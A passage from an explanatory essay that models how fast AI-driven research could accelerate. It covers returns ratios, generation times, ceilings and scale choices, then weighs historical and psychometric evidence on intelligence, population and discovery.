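This $r$, the returns ratio, is the number of times research output doubles, for a fixed number of researchers and chips, when cumulative research effort doubles. It follows from Jones's result about the workforce that if research effort grows steadily, efficiency grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast, so each doubling of cumulative effort brings $r$ doublings of efficiency. On fixed chips, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. At $r = 1.2$, the workforce more than doubles each time cumulative effort doubles, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If $r$ is only 0.8, the workforce doesn't quite double, and the next doubling of effort takes longer.

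Researchers can use the same relation to estimate $r$ from past data, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025) took this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and judged that $r$ is probably above 1, though published estimates fall both above and below 1.

The letter $r$ can cause confusion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$ in the combined equation. His exponent and the returns ratio both exceed 1 when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so either one can be used to tell whether gaps shrink, but their values usually differ. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, the returns ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

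### How long a takeoff with shrinking gaps would take

If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. If $\beta$ is 0.75 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Gap at β = 0.5 (months) | Gap at β = 0.75 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
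| 1st | 2 times | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| 6th | 64 times | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| 11th | 2,048 times | 6.0 | 33.9 |

A returns ratio above 1 does not by itself make a takeoff fast. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gaps add up to a finite total, so efficiency in the equation reaches infinity 14.9 years after the start. The first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take 7.5 of those years. In the early rounds, a 7% acceleration would also be hard to distinguish from noise.

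Even with a much higher returns ratio of 3 ($\beta = 0.2$), the first ten doublings take almost four years. The first few gaps account for most of that time, so the total depends heavily on the length of the first gap.

That gap could become much shorter when AI systems take over the research. Eth and Davidson argue that, soon after AI systems can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In Jones's equation with $\lambda = 0.6$, a workforce 100 times as large makes progress about 16 times as fast, which cuts the first gap from 12 months to 23 days. The first ten doublings would then take less than six months in the case where gaps shrink, and about 12.6 months in the case where they lengthen.

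A thousandfold gain in efficiency could arrive in little more than a year even with a returns ratio of 0.8. Most of that gain would come from the sudden increase in the workforce, and the feedback afterwards would determine whether the pace continued. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research a constant ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, a decade of progress would still arrive every year. Both calculations assume that a much larger workforce stays useful on the same chips, which it might not if experiments need more computing power.

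### More copies or better thinking

In all these calculations, $A$ is efficiency. A thousandfold gain lets the same chips run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as good as before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Economists choose efficiency because they can measure it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would do so whenever that helped more. This argument is reasonable if the systems start out as good as the best human researchers. It is less convincing if they start with gaps in their ability, because extra copies would have the same gaps.

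Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that Jones's equation allows enough weak researchers to replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

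In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff expected one large machine to outperform a group of separate scientists with the same total capacity. People exchange ideas through speech, which is slow and leaves out much of what they know, whereas every part of a machine could have detailed access to every other part. Making the machine ten times larger might then multiply its output by far more than ten. In Jones's equation, that would make $\lambda$ greater than 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.2 would raise the returns ratio from 0.8 to 1.6, so the gaps in the table would shrink instead of lengthen. Whether AI researchers would duplicate each other's work as much as people do therefore matters as much as how quickly ideas become harder to find.

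### Efficiency and capability together

Tadepalli replaces the single workforce with a list of research tasks, some of which AI systems can do and some of which only people can do. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both depend on the level of technology:

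$$\text{efficiency} \propto A^{\eta}, \qquad \text{human-only share of tasks} = A^{-\mu}$$

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies efficiency by $2^{\eta}$ (eta) and divides the human-only share by $2^{\mu}$ (mu). The parameter $\sigma$ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, describes how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others. At 0, it can't make up for any of the lack, so research goes only as fast as its slowest part.

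An explosion driven by software then requires both

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

Efficiency has to improve fast enough for the AI workforce to outgrow the rising difficulty of research, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough that those tasks don't hold back the rest. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. When $\eta = 1$, the efficiency condition is the usual one, that the returns ratio exceeds 1.

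To see why efficiency is not enough, suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. AI systems might do unlimited work on the other nine-tenths, but total research capacity would still have a ceiling, because the human researchers could at most concentrate on the remaining tasks. If $L$ is now the number of human researchers, the ceiling is

$$\frac{L}{(\text{human-only share})^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

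At $\sigma = 0$, this ceiling is ten times what the people could do alone. At 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, it is about 370 times. In either case, it rises only when AI learns to do more kinds of tasks.

Learning more tasks does not let AI systems do more total work than their computing power allows. If there are 100 human researchers, and chips that can do the work of 50 more, the total cannot exceed the work of 150 researchers, because learning a new task only divides the same computing power among more tasks. With the same chips, the number of AI workers grows only if the systems become more efficient.

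The extra condition can reverse the simple model's prediction. If $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the returns ratio is 1.2 and the simple model predicts that gaps will shrink. With $\sigma = 0.61$, however, shrinking gaps also require the human-only share to fall by about 20% for every doubling of $A$. If it falls by only 10%, the human tasks gradually become the main constraint, and each doubling eventually takes about 20% longer than the last.

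Tadepalli's condition describes what eventually happens as $A$ grows without limit, and he deliberately excludes accelerations that die away. But a temporary acceleration could last long enough to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The condition is therefore a better test of whether an explosion sustains itself than of whether a fast takeoff occurs.

The model still only partly accounts for better thinking. If an AI system improves at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, so doing a task superbly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. This assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, and it fits badly where quality matters most, such as in choosing which line of research to pursue. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement of that kind.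 The model also has no term for the computing power that experiments use, and it always leaves some tasks to people. The models thus explain the effects of more abundant AI labour fairly well, but they explain much less about the effects of cleverer AI labour.

### Adding up the gaps

Solomonoff's 1985 paper contains an early calculation of how such feedback might run away. He assumed that the cost of computing power halves every four years when people do all the research, and that the rate of halving is proportional to the number of researchers, human or artificial. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. A fixed sum spent on machines each year then buys more of them every year.

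The result depends heavily on how much is spent each year. If a year's spending would initially buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity in less than five years. It takes about eleven years at a tenth of that spending, and more than twenty-one at a hundredth. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in scientific equations usually show that the equations have stopped applying. But he thought the artificial community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

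His equations have no diminishing returns, so each halving of cost takes the same amount of research as the last ($\beta = 0$). He knew that past progress had required radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and that further progress would depend on others that nobody had yet discovered.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar calculation that combined human and machine research. He assumed that people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, while computers add to it in proportion to their power. In his model, knowledge grows linearly at first, then roughly exponentially, and then heads toward infinity.

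In that version, every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. Moravec considered this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because both the number of computers and the power of each one rise with knowledge, computing power again becomes infinite in a finite time.

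Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{(n+1)/n}, \qquad x(t) = \left(\frac{n}{n-t}\right)^{n}$$

for a quantity $x$ that starts at 1. It becomes infinite when $t = n$. At an exponent of 2, $n$ is 1 and infinity is one unit of time away. At 1.1, the exponent in the case with $\beta = 0.5$, it is ten units away, and at 1.01 it is a hundred. Any exponent above 1 gives an infinity, but it can be arbitrarily distant.

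Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. One example is $dx/dt = x(1+\log x)$, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord suggests that something close to this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues increased. Continuous equations need a rather special formula to produce such growth. Ord's main result is that it becomes normal once the model includes the time needed to build each new system.

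### Generation time

Ord simplifies Solomonoff's calculation to the series in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. In that series, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so they all fit within four years. Ord asks what a series must look like for its total time to be finite.

His answer depends on the generation time, the time one round of the self-improvement loop takes, from one system to the successor it helped build. Equations like Jones's treat the feedback as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can contribute anything. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

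$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

Each round brings a finite improvement, so ability can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite number. If they do, the improvements can stay the same size or even shrink, as long as their total grows without limit.

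For example, the continuous equation $dA/dt = A^2$, starting from $A = 1$, reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds $A^2$ to the current level, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round, but it never becomes infinite.

Shrinking gaps are not enough to meet the condition either. If round $n$ takes $12/n$ months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, but their total length grows without limit. The third and fourth rounds together take more than six months, and so do the next four, the next eight and the next sixteen. If round $n$ takes $12/n^2$ months instead, the second round takes 3 months, the third takes 1.3, and all the rounds fit within 20 months. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that machines reach infinity in finite time if their speed rises with the square of the generation number,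 but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

A series that fails Ord's condition can produce a faster takeoff than one that meets it. If round $n$ takes $12/n$ months, the series fails the condition, but the first ten rounds take 2.9 years and the first hundred take 5.2 years, by which time a round lasts less than four days. The series in the table, with gaps that shrink by 7%, meets the condition, but its first ten rounds take 7.5 years. A takeoff needs only finitely many improvements, so its speed depends on how long those improvements take.

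Generation time also differs from the time between improvements of equal size. If a company finishes a new system every six months, and successive systems multiply some measure of ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the gains are one, two, four and eight doublings. The average time per doubling then falls from six months to about three weeks. Improvements of a given size come faster, although the generation time never changes. Ord's theorem rules out an infinity in this case but allows a very fast takeoff.

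### Floors and ceilings

Generation times are unlikely to fall all the way to zero. Eth and Davidson treat the months needed to train a new system as one of the two main obstacles to a software-driven intelligence explosion. But they argue that efficiency improvements have made training runs cheaper in the past and might make them progressively shorter. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but expects each kind to reach a minimum.

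Some loops are already very short. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the code through which a model uses tools and organises its work. It takes months to develop better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower parts improve too.

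A floor would stop the gaps from shrinking, though progress could remain fast. Suppose the gaps in Solomonoff's series of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months cannot fall below three months. After four years, when computing speed would have become infinite in the original series, it has doubled five times and is 32 times its starting level. From then on, it grows sixteenfold every year. Whether a floor prevents a fast takeoff therefore depends on how low it is and how much each round achieves.

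Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would have several phases. While people do the research, doublings come at a roughly constant rate. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the gaps between doublings shrink. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the gaps are constant again, but much shorter. Finally, the systems approach some limit and the gaps lengthen. On this view, the time between discoveries could shrink for a few years, but not before or after them. How far AI advances depends largely on how many doublings fit into the fast phases.

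The standard equation cannot represent the final phase. Diminishing returns in Jones's form slow progress but never stop it, because further research always raises $A$ by something. Anyone who uses the equation has therefore assumed the supply claim, that worthwhile discoveries do not run out. Ord shows how to add a ceiling $K$. For exponential growth, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

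where $k$ sets the initial growth rate. If the ceiling is 1,000 and $A$ is 1, the correction slows growth by only 0.1%. When $A$ reaches 500 it halves the growth rate, and at 1,000 growth stops. Data from the early part of the curve would reveal almost nothing about where the ceiling is.

Ord distinguishes several ceilings that writers often treat as one. There may be a limit to intelligence, and a lower limit on the intelligence that a given amount of energy and material can support. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of that lower limit, and the best possible neural network may use the chip inefficiently. Training data may also lack information that some skills require. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these levels, so it might not produce anything close to a perfect reasoner.

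### The choice of scale

Chalmers's point that a change of scale can undo his argument also applies to $A$. Ord's example is the Elo rating, the standard measure of skill in chess, which is logarithmic. Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points in 12 months, the next 100 in 13, the next in 14 and the next in 15. The program shows diminishing returns in Elo points, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise at an accelerating rate, because each 100 points multiply them by about 1.8. Over the four steps, the odds rise by 0.8, 1.4, 2.5 and 4.4 times their original value.

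Ord notes that people seldom agree on which scale is more natural. Efficiency is a reasonable choice because every doubling means twice as much research work from the same chips.

Whether a quantity becomes infinite depends less on the scale, since its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, a system might make mistakes on 10% of its tasks and improve by one percentage point a month. It averages ten tasks per mistake at first, fifty after eight months and a hundred after nine. After ten months it makes no mistakes, so the average number of tasks per mistake is infinite, even though the error rate fell at a steady pace throughout.

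Ord thinks that a well-known measure of AI progress works in much the same way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite result would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples or thinking of original ideas.

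Any record of progress is finite, whatever scale is used, so the same data can fit both growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential, and the standard equation would suggest that ability will become infinite at some future date. If growth rates kept rising by ten percentage points a month, however, ability would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every date. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period are evidence about an explosion but can neither confirm it nor rule it out. He would also track whether the returns are changing and how far the generation time can still fall, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

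Even if an explosion in efficiency were confirmed, it would remain unclear what the systems could do with it. Ord warns that a system with unlimited computing power might still perform poorly at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Hanson sees this weakness in today's AI systems.

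## Historical comparisons: brains, populations and inventions

The equations show what would happen if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of research, but not whether it would. Both sides have looked for evidence in periods when minds improved, populations grew or tools got better. The ideal comparison would be a case where intelligence rose and everything else stayed the same, but none exists. In some periods brains, populations and culture all changed together, and in others populations and culture changed while brains stayed much the same.

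### Brain growth in human evolution

Human evolution is the closest historical comparison. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that modest changes in our ancestors' brains brought enormous gains in what they could do. Humans have landed on the Moon with brains only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, a difference that took roughly five million years to evolve. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he used figures adjusted for body size, with human brains three times as large as expected for a primate and prefrontal cortices six times as large.

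He uses this against the claim that each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. But he attributes most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning improvements in how the brain processes information, rather than to size. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner.

Another part of the argument is based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would evolve smaller brains and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in their immune systems. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have kept helping them survive and reproduce. Yudkowsky concedes that this shows the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size. He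 also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that the pressure for bigger brains has recently been weak.

His argument about pace is the most relevant to the time between discoveries. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection worked the same way throughout. He reasons that if each improvement had been far harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

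Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if the mind being improved also did the improving. In the 2008 debate he compared this to a man pushing a wheelbarrow at a speed proportional to the distance he has covered. Suppose steady outside pressure adds one unit of intelligence a year. If the pressure instead always equals the current level of intelligence, going from 1 to 2 takes about 8.3 months, from 2 to 3 takes 4.9 and from 3 to 4 takes 3.5. Each added unit takes less time, but each doubling still takes 8.3 months. Doublings would speed up only if returns were better than linear. Yudkowsky thinks they were either linear or somewhat better.

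The fossil record is too thin to support that much precision. Yudkowsky admits that a sceptic can object that three named fossils do not mark equal steps in ability. He answers that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires look to him like steady or accelerating progress. Tools are a doubtful example, since our ancestors made much the same hand axes for over a million years while their brains grew considerably.

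The effort behind the improvements may not have been constant either. Once our ancestors competed mainly through cleverness, selection on their brains could have become much stronger, perhaps strong enough to hide a steep rise in the difficulty of improving them. Yudkowsky replies that many mutations are useful only after earlier ones have spread, which limits how far stronger selection can speed up evolution. He adds that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, whereas a huge increase in selection might have produced a mostly new organ. These points make a thousandfold increase in selection less likely, but a tenfold increase would still change the result.

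Hanson objected in 2008 that an obviously flawed design may still be hard to improve. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has raised a different objection, that natural selection favoured traits that left more offspring rather than the ability to build technology as such. Human abilities may have taken off abruptly because evolution had never selected for them directly. AI developers select for useful abilities from the start, so they might get the same gains more gradually.

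### The case for culture

Hanson's main reply is that culture explains most of the human advantage. In 2008 he said only that he had "yet to comprehend" the argument from brain size. Three years later he set out his alternative in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias: "The key human advantage was accumulating insights via culture." Language let people pass on knowledge more precisely than chimpanzees can, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of these supports, and then a great deal.

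A threshold like this would also explain why a single species pulled so far ahead. If human knowledge began to accumulate and chimpanzee knowledge did not, a huge gap could open up between the two species even if their individual members differed much less. Yudkowsky had instead taken our dominance as a sign that returns to better brains did not diminish, because otherwise other species would be close behind. He pointed out that millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by being much more poisonous than the rest.

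The threshold could be sharp. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the chain of teaching breaks, on average, at the tenth handover. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A small improvement in memory or imitation could therefore greatly increase how much a group knows. In that case, better brains made better culture possible, so the two are not really competing explanations.

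Research on the "collective brain" supports Hanson. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argued in 2016 that social life and social learning drove human inventiveness. *Animal and human innovation* reports that they reject the idea that innovations come from unusually inventive individuals or require an understanding of why something works. Henrich's *What makes us smart* (2023) adds that larger, more diverse and better-connected networks of people innovate faster. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, large leaps usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas, and innovations don't depend on a specific innovator.

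In the 1820s, for example, an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They were as intelligent as before, but they could not reconstruct what their grandparents had known. They went without kayaks and bows for decades, until other Inuit arrived and taught them.

This is strong evidence that individual intelligence is not enough, but weaker evidence that more intelligence would make little difference. A thought may not depend on any specific neuron, but a brain whose neurons all worked ten times as fast would presumably think faster. Someone also has to come up with the new variants that culture passes on. *Not by transmission alone* argues that research on cultural evolution has concentrated on how ideas spread and survive, and should pay more attention to invention itself.

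Yudkowsky anticipated much of this objection. He grants that writing and large populations explain part of what humans have achieved, and that this part cannot also be credited to better brains. But he suggests that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains. He also doubts that people have exhausted the gains from communication, since AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another. The first 1% of that ability may bring most of the benefit, but Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which came after writing and seems to have brought larger gains. If AI systems did gain mainly by sharing skills better, discoveries might come sooner without any single system being more intelligent.

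### Modern brains and few inventions

The long delay before agriculture suggests that intelligence alone is not enough for rapid progress. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, settled farming, draft animals, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years. Some researchers think that fully modern brains are only about 40,000 years old, but that view is controversial, and even if it is right, progress was very limited for some 30,000 years.

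Small populations probably explain part of the delay, because scattered bands had few inventors and easily lost what they knew. Many inventions also depended on earlier ones; people could not smelt copper, for example, until they could control very hot fires. The climate may have made farming impractical until the Ice Age ended. These explanations are compatible, and the archaeological record does not show how much of the delay each accounts for.

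The rate of invention later rose enormously with little or no change in the brain, so intelligence cannot explain most of the acceleration. Greater intelligence might still speed up invention a great deal, but we cannot estimate that effect from a period in which the brain barely changed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what mattered most when they discussed farming, but neither account requires people to have become any smarter. Hanson counts only three events in the last few million years that greatly and lastingly raised growth rates: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks better ways of spreading innovations were behind all three. In June 2008 he argued that writing was unlikely to have caused farming, because few people could write and their writing did little to help farmers. Yudkowsky's account that November also put farming before writing. He accepted that farming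 may have supported a hundred times as many people, but doubted that it produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He gave more credit to what followed, as food surpluses supported full-time specialists and trade led to records of debt, which led to writing.

Better tools for thinking have a less impressive record. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson regards this as the closest anyone had come to a deliberate loop of self-improvement, and notes that it did not lead to runaway improvement. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concludes that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a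 large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison absurd, because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain. He is right that Engelbart's project did not test greater intelligence, but it does show that weak feedback, as in the example of Google's search engine, occurs in practice.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known evidence that discovery can accelerate over a very long period comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions, which Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, sums up clearly. More people have more ideas, and for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed. If $P$ is population and $A$ is technology, the simplest version is

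$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gP, \qquad P \propto A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = gP^2$$

where $g$ measures how much each person contributes. The growth rate of population is then proportional to its size, and every doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Jones's terms, this is a world without diminishing returns or duplication, in which technology supplies its own workforce.

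The long-run figures fit surprisingly well. Kremer's earliest estimates are 125,000 people in one million B.C. and a million in 300,000 B.C., which is three doublings averaging about 233,000 years each. World population doubled from three billion in 1960 to six billion in 1999, in 39 years. So a population roughly 12,000 times as large doubled about 6,000 times as fast.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas cut off several groups of people from one another. The Old World had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By about 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology and population density, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer's model predicts this ranking, but there are only five cases. The regions also differed in climate, native crops and the animals people could domesticate,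 any of which could have affected both population and technology.

The early population figures are little better than informed guesses. Hanson (2000) notes that Kremer took his three oldest estimates from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who cited no sources for them and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates and described population growth as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with faster transitions between them. With so few reliable data points before 10,000 B.C., it is hard to tell a smooth acceleration from a series of jumps. The difference matters because a smooth acceleration suggests that feedback was always at work, while jumps suggest that something new had to happen each time.

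The relation stopped holding in the twentieth century. World population has kept rising since the 1960s, but its growth rate has fallen, largely because richer families have fewer children. Some economists expect AI to restore the old feedback, because better technology would again lead to more researchers, in the form of AI systems.

Kremer's finding therefore helps the case for a fast takeoff through the number of minds rather than their quality. His model treats every person as equally inventive. But human brains were still growing during much of the million years he studied, so early growth in inventiveness could have come partly from better brains, and his data can't separate that effect from population growth.

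Large numbers also don't always make up for a lack of individual skill. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. Kasparov won, although a model based only on the number of players would have predicted that he would lose. Yudkowsky mentions the game as an illustration of how poorly groups of people combine their abilities. It was only one game, though, and voting is a crude way to pool ideas.

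### Simultaneous discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will combine them, so a culture with boats and steam engines will produce a steamboat. On this view, discoveries depend less on exceptional people than one might expect if intelligence set the pace.

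The sociologist Robert Merton went further in the early 1960s, arguing that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. He believed that many apparently unique discoveries would have been multiples too if other researchers had not heard the news and stopped working on the problem. On this view, the state of knowledge determines roughly when a discovery arrives, and the ability of any one scientist makes little difference. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted their telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day, so the telephone might have arrived almost as soon without Bell.

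Yudkowsky also argues that some discoveries have to follow others. Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, for example. He thinks this need for order is the main thing that separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh. Faster or better thinkers might complete each step sooner.

Merton still thought ability mattered. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiples, which he shared with about 30 other scientists, so replacing him took many people. Merton thought a great scientist was one who single-handedly made many discoveries that others would have made separately, and often later.

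Multiples might also arise by chance. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples are missed, some go to one man, and sometimes several men grab the same apple. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed this idea and tested it on lists of multiples, including Ogburn and Thomas's. If attempts fall at random, the number of people who reach each discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent rare events. With an average of one successful attempt per possible discovery, the chance that exactly $k$ people make it is

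$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

The result is close to the counts that Merton had published for 264 multiples.

| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good for small groups of discoverers but poor for large ones. Chance alone predicts about one discovery with six or more discoverers, but there were eleven. Perhaps some discoveries were so obvious that almost any competent researcher would have made them. The fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can count the discoveries that no one made, and other models could produce similar numbers.

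Still, the chance model undermines the argument that multiples show discoveries to be inevitable. It implies that in any given period researchers miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach, even while they make other discoveries two or three times over. More researchers, or better ones, would miss fewer. If successful attempts became three times as frequent, the average wait for any particular discovery would fall to a third of what it was. The share of available discoveries made in the period would rise less, from 63% to 95%, because more of the attempts would duplicate one another.

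Ogburn and Thomas assumed that the distribution of natural ability hardly changes from one century to the next, which is reasonable for human history. Their evidence therefore suggests that removing one talented person would make little difference to the pace of discovery, but it can't show what would happen if every researcher became much more able.

Some multiple discoveries were also made far apart in time. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic laws of heredity by breeding peas and presented them in 1865, but few scientists paid attention. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reached the same laws in 1900, 35 years later. The necessary knowledge and equipment had been available all that time, so a more capable scientific community might have rediscovered the laws much sooner, or recognised what Mendel had found.

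## Studies of ability and output among human researchers

In the historical comparisons, brains, populations and culture often changed together, but researchers who work in the same field at the same time share its tools, literature and open problems. Comparing the abler ones with the less able is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of the solving claim, that a smarter searcher solves a given problem sooner. Psychologists and economists have done this by measuring people's ability when they were young and counting their papers, citations and patents years later. Output is a reasonable substitute for the timing of individual discoveries, which these studies don't measure, because someone who publishes twice as many comparable papers over a career waits half as long between them on average.

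### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000. They compared each person's score with the mathematics papers and citations they had accumulated by 2015, allowing for country and year of competition.

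The average score was 16 out of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Over the 26 points between an average score and a perfect one, these differences compound to about twice as many papers and three times as many citations. Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

The gap was widest for exceptional work. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. But this ratio depends on very few people, since only about nine participants (roughly 0.2%) won a Fields Medal.

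The study's main weakness is that it partly measures who stayed in mathematics. Only about 22% of participants took a doctorate in the subject, and each extra point scored raised the chance of doing so by one percentage point. A low scorer who became a programmer counts as having produced almost nothing, however good a mathematician he might have been. A high score may also bring opportunities or build confidence, and Agarwal and Gaule concede in an appendix that they cannot test this directly.

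### Differences within the top 1%

For decades, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children in the top 1% of ability. By age 13 they took the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for much older students. It is hard enough to show differences between these children, which ordinary school tests are too easy to do.

Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow tracked 1,586 people for more than 25 years in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008). Among participants with the same highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Differences in degree level therefore don't fully explain why the higher scorers were more productive. But having at least one patent or publication is weak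 evidence of how much a person discovered, and no evidence of how quickly.

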